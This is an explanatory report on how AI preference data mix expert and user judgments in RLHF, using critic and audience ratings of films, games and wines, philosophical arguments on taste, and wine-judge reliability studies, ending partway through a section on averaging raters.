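# Combining Expert and User Judgments in AI Preference Data: What Film, Game and Wine Ratings Show

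## How ratings become AI training data, and who does the rating

Preference data are records of which of two or more AI answers a person judged better. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these records to train the models to give answers that people like, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paid crowdworkers, specialists with degrees in the subject, and ordinary chatbot users all provide these judgments. These groups often disagree, so whoever assembles the data has to decide how much weight to give each group. Publishers of film, game and wine ratings have dealt with a similar problem for decades, and have built up a long record of critics and consumers scoring the same items.

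### From comparisons to a trained model

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a vast body of web text. They then train it on example requests with good answers, a stage called instruction tuning, so that it responds to a request instead of just continuing the text. After that, they use human preferences to train it further. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documents of six model families, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, and found the same basic way of collecting preferences in all of them.

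A person reads a prompt and two answers to it and picks the better one. In *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, Lambert gives an example in which both answers explain why the sky is blue. One says that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones; the other says it has to do with light and the atmosphere "and stuff". The rater picks the first. Developers collect judgments like this because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, and because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. Some developers ask raters to rank several answers at once. For InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, people ranked four to nine answers at a time, and OpenAI split each ranking into pairs, so nine answers gave up to 36 comparisons.

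The developers then fit a reward model to the comparisons. This is usually a language model with a modified last layer, so that it produces a single number, the reward, for any prompt and answer. The link between rewards and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^-(rA - rB))

Here rA and rB are the rewards of the two answers, and e is the constant 2.718... Equal rewards give a probability of one half. If 75% of people prefer A, the odds are three to one, and the corresponding reward gap is the natural logarithm of 3 (ln 3), about 1.10. At 90%, the gap is ln 9, about 2.20. The predictions depend only on the gap, so adding 10 to every reward would change none of them, and a single reward means nothing without another to compare it with.

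In practice most pairs get one verdict or a handful, so developers don't work out the gaps pair by pair. They adjust the reward model over the whole dataset until the recorded choices come out as probable as possible. (Formally, they minimise the sum of -ln P over all the choices people made. For a pair on which 75 of 100 verdicts favour A, that sum is smallest at a gap of 1.10.)

The formula has no term for who made the choice. Suppose 90% of experts and 60% of users prefer A, and each group supplies half of the verdicts. The combined share is 75% and the fitted gap is 1.10, the same as for a single population in which 75% prefer A. Fitting the groups separately would give gaps of 2.20 for experts and 0.41 for users. This report uses "pooling" to mean combining several groups' judgments in one dataset without recording or using who gave them, which the standard method does by default.

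Other information is lost too. Raters in Anthropic's early work could mark how strongly they preferred an answer, but the researchers left out the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert lists some of what the single number combines: helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste, along with the rater's culture and even the rating interface.

In the last step, the language model writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, because the reward model only approximates people's preferences and its scores are less reliable for answers unlike the ones people compared.

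Many developers have since simplified or automated parts of this process. Direct preference optimization, for example, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. AI models also supply many of the verdicts that people used to give, though Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, notes that the balance between human and AI verdicts in the latest models is unknown. The choice of human raters still matters, because developers commonly check an AI judge by how often it agrees with them. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) points out that this agreement rate depends partly on which people the developers hired.

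### Who supplies the judgments

The fullest public accounts of who the raters are date from 2022 and 2023. Chalkidis, who gathered the details given here, found almost nothing comparable for recent models. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, selecting them partly for how well they agreed with its own researchers. Three quarters were under 35, about nine in ten had a degree, and just over half lived in Southeast Asia. Anthropic hired US-based workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and later through Upwork. It kept the most prolific workers and did not filter them for agreement. Both groups would normally be called crowdworkers, but they are different rater populations, and any agreement among OpenAI's contractors came partly from how they were hired.

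Other projects recruit experts. Each of the 10,461 comparisons in MultiPref, a public dataset, has two verdicts from ordinary crowdworkers and two from experts, whom *ResponseRank* (2025) describes as people with a graduate degree in the relevant domain. More broadly, "expert" can mean anyone chosen for training, profession or screened skill, including a film critic, a wine judge or a biologist who grades answers about cells. The critic and the wine judge have practised judging the kind of thing they rate, but the biologist, who knows about cells, may never have compared explanations of them for a living.

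Users are the remaining source. ChatGPT has at times shown people two answers side by side and asked which they prefer, many products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and visitors to the public site Arena compare answers from different models and can declare a tie. This feedback is cheap to collect and comes from the people the product is for, but it includes a lot of careless clicking. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a statistical model that estimates how attentive each user is, so that developers can separate the useful feedback from the rest. Companies train models on users' clicks in some applications and only evaluate models with them in others. AI datasets often use paid crowdworkers in place of users, which is convenient, but crowdworkers may be a poor substitute because they are paid to read answers they didn't need.

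Publishers of cultural ratings mostly keep expert and user ratings separate. Rotten Tomatoes, a film and television site, shows the percentage of positive ratings from critics as the Tomatometer and from audiences as the Popcornmeter. Metacritic, which also covers games and albums, averages critics' reviews into a Metascore, giving some publications more weight. It also collects visitors' votes but leaves them out of the Metascore, according to its FAQ, *How We Create the Metascore Magic*. In wine, critics publish scores in magazines and newsletters, panels of judges award medals at competitions, and drinkers rate bottles on apps such as Vivino. Someone choosing a film can compare the critic and audience scores and decide whom to believe, but developers who use a single reward model make that decision before training starts, possibly without noticing.

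### Correlation, reliability, consensus and strictness

Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, from 1 (perfectly in step) through 0 (no linear relation) to -1 (perfectly opposed). It doesn't depend on how high the scores are overall, so two critics' scores can correlate perfectly even if one critic always gives two points less.

The invented ratings below, out of 10, are enough to define the other terms. Ana and Cleo each taste the same four wines twice, without knowing that the wines are repeated, and Ben tastes them once.

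| Rater | Wine 1 | Wine 2 | Wine 3 | Wine 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, first tasting | 9 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Ana, second tasting | 9 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Ben | 7 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Cleo, first tasting | 4 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 6.5 |
| Cleo, second tasting | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 6.5 |

Reliability is how closely a rater repeats their own judgment of the same item, and consensus is how closely different raters agree about the same items. These definitions follow *Reliability and Consensus of Experienced Wine Judges* (Ashton, 2012), which treats reliability and consensus as necessary conditions for expertise. Ana's scores from her two tastings correlate at 0.92 and Cleo's at 0.99, so both raters are reliable. On the first tasting, Ana's scores correlate at 1 with Ben's, the highest possible consensus, and at -1 with Cleo's, the lowest.

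Strictness is a tendency to score everything lower than other raters do, regardless of which items the rater prefers. Ben, who is strict, ranks the wines in the same order as Ana but scores each one two points lower.

A correlation alone would not show that Ben is strict, and comparing averages would not show that Ana and Cleo want opposite things. Combining the scores can also hide their disagreement. The mean of Ana's and Cleo's first scores is 6.5 for each of the four wines, although neither thinks the wines are equally good.

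The effect of strictness also depends on how people give their judgments. If Ben and Ana were asked only which of two wines is better, they would choose alike every time, and Ben's scoring two points lower would not affect the data. This is one advantage of training on comparisons. With approval buttons, strictness matters again. If each rater clicks thumbs-up for any wine they think deserves 6 or more, Ana (on her first tasting) approves three wines and Ben approves one.

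### What a gap between two groups can consist of

Critics and audiences, or experts and crowdworkers, can disagree because of random error, because one group rates more strictly, because they are answering different questions, or because their tastes differ. Usually more than one of these causes is present, and each calls for a different remedy.

Random error is the part of a rating that would change if the same person judged the same item again, because of things like fatigue, a slip of the mouse or the wine tasted just before. If the errors are independent, averaging 100 ratings cuts the typical random error to a tenth of that of a single rating. A film with thousands of audience ratings therefore has very little random error in its average, while a comparison with two expert verdicts may have a great deal. More ratings from the same group don't reduce the other components of error, such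 as the group's strictness.

Cao and Stokes (2010), in *Evaluation of Wine Judge Performance through Three Characteristics*, used a similar list. They examined the judges at an American wine competition for bias, variation and the ability to discriminate between wines, and the first two are close to strictness and random error. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, in their book *Noise*, divide the variability of professional judgment into three types. As strategy+business summarises them in *How noisy is your company*, level noise is variation in people's average responses, occasion noise is variation in the same person's responses, and pattern noise is variation in how individuals respond to particular cases. Level and occasion noise correspond fairly well to strictness and random error. Pattern noise is nearest to taste, but "noise" is a misleading word for taste, because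 two people can like different films without either being mistaken, whereas an insurance company has a problem if two of its underwriters price the same policy differently.

The *Noise* categories also leave out the possibility that raters are answering different questions. OpenAI, for example, told its InstructGPT contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same person could reasonably prefer one answer under the first instruction and the other under the second. Anthropic's early raters mostly decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, so some of the difference between their verdicts and those of OpenAI's raters would come from the instructions.

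A taste difference is a difference in which items people prefer. It is hard to observe directly because it is what remains after the other three are removed. Cleo repeats her ranking almost perfectly, so her disagreement with Ana isn't random error, and their averages are equal, so it isn't strictness. But Ana may have been scoring how well the wine was made while Cleo scored what she would like with dinner. The table would look the same whether they had different tastes or were answering different questions, so one would have to find out what each of them thought the question was.

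Researchers dispute how much of the disagreement in AI data reflects real differences in judgment. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, separate annotation errors, such as sloppiness or misread instructions, from legitimate variation in human judgment, and argue that datasets should preserve the variation. They cite an analysis by Zhang and colleagues, who found disagreement in more than 30% of the examples in MultiPref and another dataset, HelpSteer2, and attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to pure error. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) is more sceptical. It argues that many recorded responses express no real preference, and that researchers should establish that a preference exists before deciding how to combine it with others. The two positions are partly compatible, since a disagreement may reflect neither a plain error nor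 a difference in taste. Asking people the same question twice would help to show whether they have a real preference, but it wouldn't be decisive, because someone with no view on the content could still pick the longer answer both times.

### Why film, game and wine ratings are useful evidence

To measure a gap between experts and users, a researcher needs both groups to judge the same items and needs to know who gave which verdict. AI datasets often lack one or the other. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) reports that researchers often release only a single combined label per item or leave out the raters' characteristics. Jha tried to compare rater populations in four public collections but couldn't in two of them, PRISM and HelpSteer2. PRISM contains conversations between language models and participants from 75 countries. It describes the participants in detail, but only one takes part in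 each conversation, so no two people rate the same item. HelpSteer2 had combined scores and no rater identities when Jha examined it, though its makers have since added individual annotations, according to Xu and colleagues. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) lists a number of datasets that do report who the raters were, but mostly by age, gender, education or country, which are more useful for other comparisons than for one between experts and users.

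The companies' own data would be more informative, but they are mostly unavailable. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

Rotten Tomatoes lists critics' and audiences' verdicts on the same film under separate names, and it covers decades of films. Some wine competition organisers have served judges the same wine more than once, which provides a rarer kind of data that can be used to measure reliability directly.

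The comparison with AI has limits. Audiences mostly rate films they chose to see, whereas a paid rater judges whatever comes up next, so the two groups' scores can differ partly because of who chose to see the film. Critics and audiences may also have different questions in mind, as Ana and Cleo might. And an answer about a drug dose can be wrong in a way that a film or a wine can't, so a medical expert has a kind of authority that no film or wine critic has. The size of the gap between critics and audiences is therefore a poor guide to the gap between doctors and patients rating medical answers. How gaps arise and the arithmetic of averaging them apply much better to AI ratings.

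## Deciding what the ratings are meant to establish

Whoever builds a preference dataset has to decide what the ratings are for before deciding whom to hire. A pharmacist's verdict on whether a drug dose is right should count for more than a patient's, but pharmacists are a poor choice for judging whether patients can follow the answer, because they already know the subject. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) surveyed prominent papers on RLHF and found three different ideas of what raters contribute, which developers seldom defended or even told apart.

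### Extension, evidence and authority

In what Coyne calls the extension model, raters stand in for the system's designers, who know what they want but have no time to judge every answer themselves. A designer can overrule a rater because the ratings are meant to capture the designers' own view. OpenAI's researchers described InstructGPT this way, writing that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They answered raters' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room and used 75% agreement with their own verdicts as a soft cut-off when hiring raters.

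On the evidence model, raters know something the designers don't, so designers who ignore them are likely to get something wrong. The evidence may concern a fact, such as whether a substance is toxic at a given dose, or what a community believes or prefers, such as whether people find a phrase offensive. Coyne places Anthropic's early work under this model because the researchers left the crowdworkers to interpret the key terms and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd.

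On the authority model, raters settle a matter instead of informing the designers about it. Coyne compares them to a small legislature, whose decisions give the designers a reason to act even when the designers think those decisions are mistaken. A single crowdworker lacks this authority. Coyne thinks a group might acquire it if the group is a random or representative sample of the population and the company agrees to follow its verdicts. Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, is one method that fits this model. It models each rater separately and requires the developer to choose which groups decide whether a comment counts as toxic, and in what proportions.

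Coyne draws different practical advice from each model:

| Role of the raters | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check the ratings | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Agreement with the designers' own labels and with other raters | Usually one verdict per item |
| Evidence of a fact | People with knowledge of the subject | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement with other raters | Usually one verdict per item |
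| Evidence of preferences | A representative sample, or good judges of public opinion | Would most people find this offensive? | Not by agreement with anyone | The share of raters on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Not by agreement with anyone | Whatever is fair; majority rule is a common starting point |

Many instructions fit several rows. OpenAI told its InstructGPT raters to ensure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and a rater could take that as a request to apply company policy, their own judgment or the standards of their community. If raters interpret it differently, the dataset mixes answers to different questions, and nobody can separate them afterwards. Coyne suspects this explains some of the low agreement between raters that researchers often report.

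The authority model is the least familiar of the three, and Coyne answers three objections to it. One is that "authority" is a grand word for people clicking at a screen. Coyne means only that raters can give others a somewhat binding reason that doesn't depend on the raters knowing better. Another is that raters always assess some quality, such as harmfulness, and so can only supply evidence about it. Coyne replies that some questions are so open, and some cases so hard, that answering them is closer to making a decision. That seems right, but a question like "which do you prefer?" could also come from an opinion poll. You can't tell from the wording alone which model is in use, and what the company has committed to do with the result matters more.

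The last objection is that the raters can't have any authority over the company because it writes the questions and pays them. Coyne points out that governments set up independent agencies and then let those agencies constrain them. The comparison holds only while the company lets the raters' verdicts stand. If it keeps the right to discard verdicts it dislikes, the raters have no more authority over it than people answering a poll.

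Some roles can be combined. A jury's verdict carries weight partly because jurors have heard the evidence and partly because a court drew them at random, so the roles of evidence and authority can support each other. If designers only want raters to track the truth, extension becomes evidence, and the designers should hire people who know the subject. Extension and authority can't be combined, because a company that removes raters for disagreeing with its staff takes away the independence that gave them their standing. Coyne warns that a company might advertise its raters as experts or as representatives of the public while keeping control of the outcome. Some of the responsibility for harmful answers would then appear to pass to the raters, although most of it would still belong to the company.

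### When agreement is a fair test

Researchers often report how closely raters agree as a measure of a dataset's quality. This makes sense when the ratings are meant to establish a fact, but not when they are meant to record people's tastes. Ana and Cleo, the invented wine tasters, ranked four wines in exactly opposite orders. If a merchant hired them to identify spoiled bottles, at least one of them is bad at the job, and the merchant needs to find out which. But if the merchant wanted to learn what customers like, the tasters' disagreement is a finding about customers, and dropping Cleo to raise the agreement figure would make the data worse.

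The same distinction affects how to combine verdicts. If 60% of raters call a dose safe, the split shows only that some of them are wrong. But if 60% of a representative sample find a joke offensive, that percentage is what the developer wanted to know. A standard reward model fits the same gap to both splits, so it doesn't distinguish confusion from differences in taste.

On factual questions, the usual justification for taking the majority verdict is Condorcet's jury theorem. If raters err independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority is more reliable than any one of them, and it becomes more reliable as the group grows. With 11 raters who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 92% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 25% of the time. Laypeople could easily be right less than half the time on a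 technical question if the wrong answer is more fluent than the right one, and adding more of them would then make the majority less reliable. Fallible experts are still worth hiring if they are right more often than not and err independently, which they won't do if they all learned the same mistake from the same textbook.

### The case for experts

It is easier to explain why an expert should have special standing on a drug dose, which has a right answer, than on how good a poem is or how well written a chatbot's answer is. David Hume gave the classic argument for such standing in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). He began with the opposing view that "all sentiment is right", because a feeling of pleasure refers to nothing beyond itself and so nobody can be mistaken in having it. He then observed that nobody holds this view consistently, since anyone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby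 with Milton would strike other readers as absurd.

1. Some qualities in works of art tend to please people everywhere. Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome, and two thousand years later he still pleased them in Paris and London.
2. These qualities may be faint, or mixed up with others, and many people miss them through inexperience, inattention or prejudice.
3. Some people miss much less than others do.
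4. The joint verdict of those people is therefore the best standard of what is beautiful.

Hume lists five traits that identify such people. They have good sense, which lets them see how the parts of a work fit together and whether it achieves its purpose. They have delicacy, the ability to notice small ingredients in a mixture. They have practice in the art, have compared many works of different quality, and are free of prejudice.

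He illustrates delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a large cask and call it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. The story also shows that agreement is not a reliable test of accuracy. The bystanders all wrongly dismissed the tasters, who were both right even though they named different flaws. The tasters did agree that the wine was good, so a researcher measuring their consensus would get a different result depending on whether the question was about the wine's overall quality or its flaws.

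AI datasets usually define an expert as someone with a degree in the subject. A degree is evidence of at most one or two of Hume's five marks, and an experienced crowdworker may have had more practice and made more comparisons than a professor. Hume's freedom from prejudice also requires critics to take up the position of the audience the author wrote for. By this standard, a cardiologist judges badly if they mark down an answer to a patient because it omits what another cardiologist would want to know.

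John Stuart Mill proposed a simpler test in *Utilitarianism*. As Gibbs (1986) restates it in *Higher and Lower Pleasures*, one pleasure is better than another if all or almost all of the people competently acquainted with both clearly prefer it. The premises are that nobody can compare two things while knowing only one, and that the settled preference of those who know both is the only available measure of quality.

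Mill's test requires judges to know both options well, but they needn't be professionals. Someone who has spent a month with each of two chatbots passes it, while a paid expert who has skimmed one answer from each arguably doesn't. The test also can't settle which option is better when competent judges split 60–40, as they often will. People who get to know something demanding well, like opera, are largely those who took to it early on, so their preference may be a poor guide to what everyone else would come to prefer.

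Hume exempted some differences in taste from expert correction. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and one person may like concise writing while another likes it rich and copious. Hume thought such preferences were blameless and that no standard could decide between them. Whether a chatbot's answers should be short or long is a similar question, at least when both versions contain what the reader needs, so by Hume's argument, experts have no special claim to settle it.

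### Finding good judges, and reasons to follow them

Hume's critics have long accused him of arguing in a circle. In the philosopher Peter Kivy's version, good works are those that good critics approve, good critics are those with the five marks, and those with the five marks are the critics who approve good works. Windsor (2023) defends Hume in *Not Circular*. A critic can show good sense and freedom from prejudice outside art, and practice and comparison require only that the critic has seen many works, good and bad. Delicacy is the difficult mark because it means noticing what makes a work good or bad, which is the thing in dispute.

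Windsor's solution is to start with works that have pleased people for centuries. People can identify these as good art without relying on any particular critic, then draw general rules from them and use those rules to test critics. Windsor imagines two visitors to the National Gallery arguing about paintings by Caravaggio. One points out that in *The Supper at Emmaus* a disciple's receding hand is far too large. The other, who accepts that bad proportions are a flaw in this kind of painting, has to admit missing it. After several such disagreements, the second visitor has good reason to trust the first one's judgment.

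The test of time is slow and imperfect. Caravaggio was out of favour from the mid-seventeenth century until the early twentieth. Robson argues in *Aesthetic Testimony and the Test of Time* that long admiration is good evidence that a work is excellent, but that neglect shows little, partly because critics have systematically undervalued works because of the artist's sex, race or class.

Even if the circularity is resolved, one can still ask why these five marks are the right ones. Hume appealed to universal agreement that they are valuable. Windsor doubts that the agreement is universal, since some dance music may be best appreciated by people too intoxicated to have much good sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* describes a dispute about whether Hume's judges are ideal judges who never disagree or real people, who keep some biases and are the only judges developers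 can hire.

Developers can't wait two centuries to see whether a chatbot's answer lasts, so they need another independent way to check raters' judgments, as the key in the cask did for the wine tasters. Factual questions often allow this, since raters' judgments can be compared with a pharmacist's reference book or with whether a program runs or crashes. Developers can also slip answers with known errors into the raters' work and see who catches them. This differs from checking raters against the designers' opinions, because the designers could fail the test too. Questions of style rarely have such an independent check. If developers choose raters for their good taste but judge that taste by agreement with people who supposedly already have it, they are reasoning in the circle that Kivy described. OpenAI's hiring of raters who agreed with its researchers wasn't circular, because the aim was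 to reproduce the researchers' judgment, but citing the ratings as proof that the researchers had judged well would have been.

Even if a developer can find good critics, why should anyone else care what they like? Jerrold Levinson, a philosopher of art, called this the real problem with Hume's standard. As Riggle (2013) summarises his position in *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal*, ideal critics are people who can fully appreciate masterpieces, and a work's value lies in its capacity to give such people rewarding experiences. On this view, their approval is a sign that a work has something rewarding to offer, and anyone who wants more rewarding experiences has a reason to develop their own taste in the same direction.

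In a later paper, *On the Aesthetic Ideal*, Riggle (2015) imagines a man called Oliver who loves Proust and Radiohead and is fairly indifferent to Mozart. An ideal critic offers him access to all the beauty in the world. Oliver hesitates because becoming an ideal critic might weaken his attachment to the works that matter most to him, which Riggle considers a serious reason. Levinson had worried instead that perfected taste would make everyone alike, and replied that ideal critics could still have different favourites among equally good works. In *Why Ideal Critics are Not Ideal*, Kieran (2008) raises the more practical doubt that people are unlikely to know reliably how an idealised version of themselves would respond to a work.

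Levinson's answer is reasonable for someone who wants to spend years learning to love paintings, but much weaker for someone who asks a chatbot how to bleed a radiator and will read the reply once. A connoisseur's taste in technical prose matters to that reader only if it predicts what will help them, which a developer can check by asking readers.

In *Distinction* (1979), the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu objected to the idea of disinterested good taste. He argued that preferences in art, music and food follow class and education, and that people use "good taste" to mark their social rank. Katai's 2024 thesis applies this criticism to Hume's critics. If Bourdieu is right, a panel of graduates might mark down an answer because it sounds uneducated, while believing their objection is that it's imprecise.

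One reply is that a skill can be real even if mostly privileged people have had the chance to acquire it, just as the key was in the cask whatever the tasters' class. But this reply works only where there is a fact to check the experts' judgment against, and Robson's point about neglected artists suggests that class has distorted that judgment. Katai offers a different reply, drawn from the philosopher Alexander Nehamas, that critics can be useful by offering varied interpretations without setting a standard for anyone. That may suit film reviewers, but it helps little with a reward model, which turns the raters' verdicts into a standard whether they wanted one or not. A developer can test for Bourdieu's effect directly by having experts rate the same content in formal and colloquial English and checking whether their accuracy ratings change.

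### The case for users

The case for ordinary judges is at least as old as Hume's essay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of the Aesthetic* quotes the French critic Jean-Baptiste Dubos, who observed that people can tell whether a ragout is good by tasting it, without knowing the rules of cooking. Kant later wrote that if a poem did not please him, he would refuse to listen to any critic's proof that it was beautiful.

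For AI, the argument is that users have the most to gain or lose from the product's everyday quality because they live with it, and that each user is the best authority on whether they enjoyed an answer. If the ratings are meant to establish what users enjoy, experts shouldn't correct them. An expert who rates an answer differently may not be contradicting the users, just as a wine critic who rates how a bottle will age isn't contradicting an amateur who rates how it tastes tonight.

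The first premise doesn't cover paid crowdworkers, whose verdicts are at best predictions of what users would say.

The second premise is sound but narrow. Users can't be wrong about having enjoyed an answer, but they can be wrong about whether it was true, and often they asked because they didn't know. They can also be wrong about whether they understood it, since a smooth explanation can leave someone confident and mistaken. A thumbs-up given seconds after reading doesn't show whether they made either mistake. Some errors become apparent only later, when the radiator leaks or the tax office writes back, and few people then return to change their rating. Asking users again after a week would catch some of these errors, but not wrong answers that did no visible harm.

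Users' authority over their own enjoyment also doesn't extend to harm to others. Someone who asks for help writing a threatening letter to a former partner may be delighted with the result, but the former partner, who has the best claim to be heard, is not among the raters. Adding more users wouldn't fix this, because the users of a product are not a representative sample of the people it affects. Coyne suggests that people exposed to a kind of harm are often better placed than outsiders to foresee it. For foreseeing harm, a varied group of raters would be more useful than one that matches the population's proportions.

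### One medical answer, judged three ways

Both cases suit some questions and are poorly suited to others, but a single preference verdict combines the answers to all of them. Coyne therefore advises developers to split a judgment into separate dimensions and choose the model and the raters for each. An invented example shows how this might work.

Someone with flu asks a chatbot how many 500 mg paracetamol tablets an adult can take in a day, and mentions also taking a cold remedy. Answer A gives the usual limit of eight tablets in 24 hours and warns that many cold remedies contain paracetamol, which counts towards the limit, but it is written as densely as a package leaflet. Answer B gives the same limit in two friendly sentences and leaves out the warning. If asked only which answer is better, users might well choose B, while pharmacists might well choose A.

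Accuracy is a matter of fact, so the evidence model applies. Coyne uses medication dosage as an example and notes that designers have no special knowledge of it. Pharmacists or doctors should judge whether anything in each answer is wrong or dangerously incomplete. It is sensible to check whether they agree with one another and to include a few test answers with known errors. If the experts disagree, someone should look up the facts before settling for a majority vote. Users' opinions should not count here, because users can't see mistakes like the missing warning.

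Clarity is also a matter of fact, but here the fact is whether readers understand the answer. The raters should be people without medical training, including some who read with difficulty. A pharmacist is a poor judge of clarity because they can fill in gaps from their own knowledge. The developer could ask readers how many tablets they would now take, rather than whether the answer was clear. If 80% get it right, the result is 80%. The developer should not remove readers just because they disagree with the others, since the 20% who misunderstood are the people it most needs to know about.

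Tone has no correct answer. Coyne would mostly leave style to the company, which has a legitimate interest in how its product addresses people. This follows the extension model, with raters applying a written house style. But if the company's policy is simply that patients should feel respected, the raters should be patients, and the figure to report is the share who felt respected. Experts' judgments of tone deserve no special weight, except where tone affects safety. Whether a cheerful answer makes people ignore a warning, for example, is a factual question that a developer could test.

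Splitting the judgment shows, as a single preference could not, that the answer to aim for would combine A's warning with B's plain language. A model trained only on overall verdicts might learn to be friendly or thorough, depending on who supplied most of the verdicts.

The dimensions aren't completely independent. Leaving out a warning makes an answer easier to follow. A rater who likes the tone may also be more generous about the facts, though having different people judge each dimension reduces this problem. Separate ratings cost more to collect and to train on, but Coyne cites experiments in which they worked better than overall ratings.

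The developer still has to decide what to do when the dimensions conflict. Coyne admits that the proposal leaves this open, but points out that any single reward already contains an implicit weighting of its parts. In this example, an answer with a dangerous omission should obviously lose, however pleasant it is, and that rule needs no numerical weights. Where there is no such rule, someone has to decide how to weigh friendliness against precision, which raises the same choice between extension, evidence and authority, now about the weighting.

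The company also has to decide first whether the chatbot should answer at all, which none of the three dimensions covers. If the user seemed to be at risk of self-harm, pharmacists could say what dose is dangerous and psychiatrists could estimate how a refusal would affect the user. People with those facts might still disagree about how to balance one person's safety against everyone else's access to information. The company could decide for itself, which would at least make clear who is responsible. Or it could put the policy to a representative panel and agree in advance to follow the result.

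## Checking whether raters agree with themselves and with each other

Ratings are of little use if the same person would give a different verdict tomorrow. Developers can test for this by showing raters the same item twice without telling them. Organisers of the California State Fair wine competition have done this with their judges for years, and the results give reason for caution about relying on a few experts.

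### Three glasses from one bottle

Hodgson (2008) analysed these tests from 2005 to 2008 in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*. Each panel of four judges tasted a flight of 30 wines, with three glasses from the same bottle hidden among them. The judges' scores translated into gold, silver, bronze or no award. Between 65 and 70 judges took the test each year.

Judges didn't know which glasses matched, so they couldn't simply repeat a score from memory. Differences between bottles couldn't explain differences in their scores either. The matching glasses came at different points in the flight, so tiredness or the previous wine could have affected a score, but such effects count as random error.

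About 10% of the judges kept all three glasses within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine medals ranging from bronze to gold, and the rest were in between. Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about those they liked. Hodgson also used analysis of variance, which divides the spread in a set of scores among its possible causes, and found that the panels' awards depended solely on the wine in only about half of the panels.

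A judge can pass a test like this by luck. Someone who picked gold, silver, bronze or no award at random, with equal chances, would give three glasses the same result one time in 16. In *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges*, Hodgson and Cao (2013) calculated a judge's probability of passing by chance under stricter and looser definitions of a "similar" score. When they applied their test to the results of a major competition, few judges passed, and many of those who failed had extensive experience in the wine industry.

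Repeat tastings can expose an unreliable judge, but a judge can pass them without being able to tell good wines from bad. Someone who gives every wine a bronze, for example, will repeat their verdicts perfectly.

Experience didn't make the wine judges consistent, which is awkward for AI developers. A company that hires raters for their degrees, without checking whether they give the same item the same rating twice, is relying on the same kind of credential that these judges had.

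### Agreement between judges

Wine producers often enter the same wine in several competitions, so the panels can be compared. In *An Analysis of the Concordance Among 13 U.S. Wine Competitions*, Hodgson (2009) found 2,440 wines entered in more than three of the competitions. Of these, 47% won at least one gold medal, but 84% of the gold medallists also received no award at another competition. Winning gold at one competition made a wine no more likely to win gold at another.

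If that is right, producers can win gold medals by entering many competitions. An ordinary wine with a one-in-ten chance of gold at each competition would have a 47% chance of winning at least one in six entries (1 - 0.9^6).

We can't tell from the medal counts whether the judges were inconsistent or each panel had its own steady standard, because both would produce wines that win gold in one place and nothing in another. De Nicolò and Dubois (2025), in *Quality Certification under Uncertainty*, likewise distinguish between two risks for producers, the choice of jury within a competition and differences in standards between competitions. To reduce the first risk, they propose adjusting for how each judge uses the scale and ranking one group of wines above another only when the difference is statistically significant.

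Later work is more favorable to most judges. *Rate the Raters* (Bodington, 2021) measured how closely the scores of 54 judges followed those of their colleagues, using 2,811 wines from a commercial competition. Most judges showed a strong positive correlation, but the ratings of about 10% were indistinguishable from random ones. *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings* (Bodington, 2023) reports that correlations between pairs of judges at the 2019 State Fair mostly fell between 0.3 and 0.7, well above chance but well below perfect agreement.

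A judge whose scores are unrelated to the other judges' could be guessing or could have a steady but unusual taste. Only hidden repeats would show which, so this evidence isn't enough to dismiss that bottom 10%.

Ashton's 2012 review compared wine judges with experienced professionals in other fields, and found that the wine judges agreed less with themselves (reliability) and with each other (consensus). One plausible reason is that many professionals eventually learn whether they were right, as a weather forecaster does the next day. A wine judge who gives a gold medal to a dull wine may never find out, and neither may someone who misjudges a chatbot's answer.

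### What averaging can repair

Raters who agree only a little can still produce a dependable average if there are enough of them. How many it takes depends on a formula that the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910:

Reliability of the average = kρ/(1 + (k - 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of raters, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the scores of two typical raters from the same group. The result is the correlation to expect between the average score of these k raters and the average score of another k raters like them.

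Suppose two experts' scores correlate at 0.5, and each expert's scores have a variance (the standard measure of spread) of 100. Then 50 of that variance comes from something the experts share, and the other 50 is specific to each expert. Averaging the two experts' scores keeps the shared 50 but halves the rest to 25. The shared part is now 50 out of 75, so the reliability of the average is 0.67.

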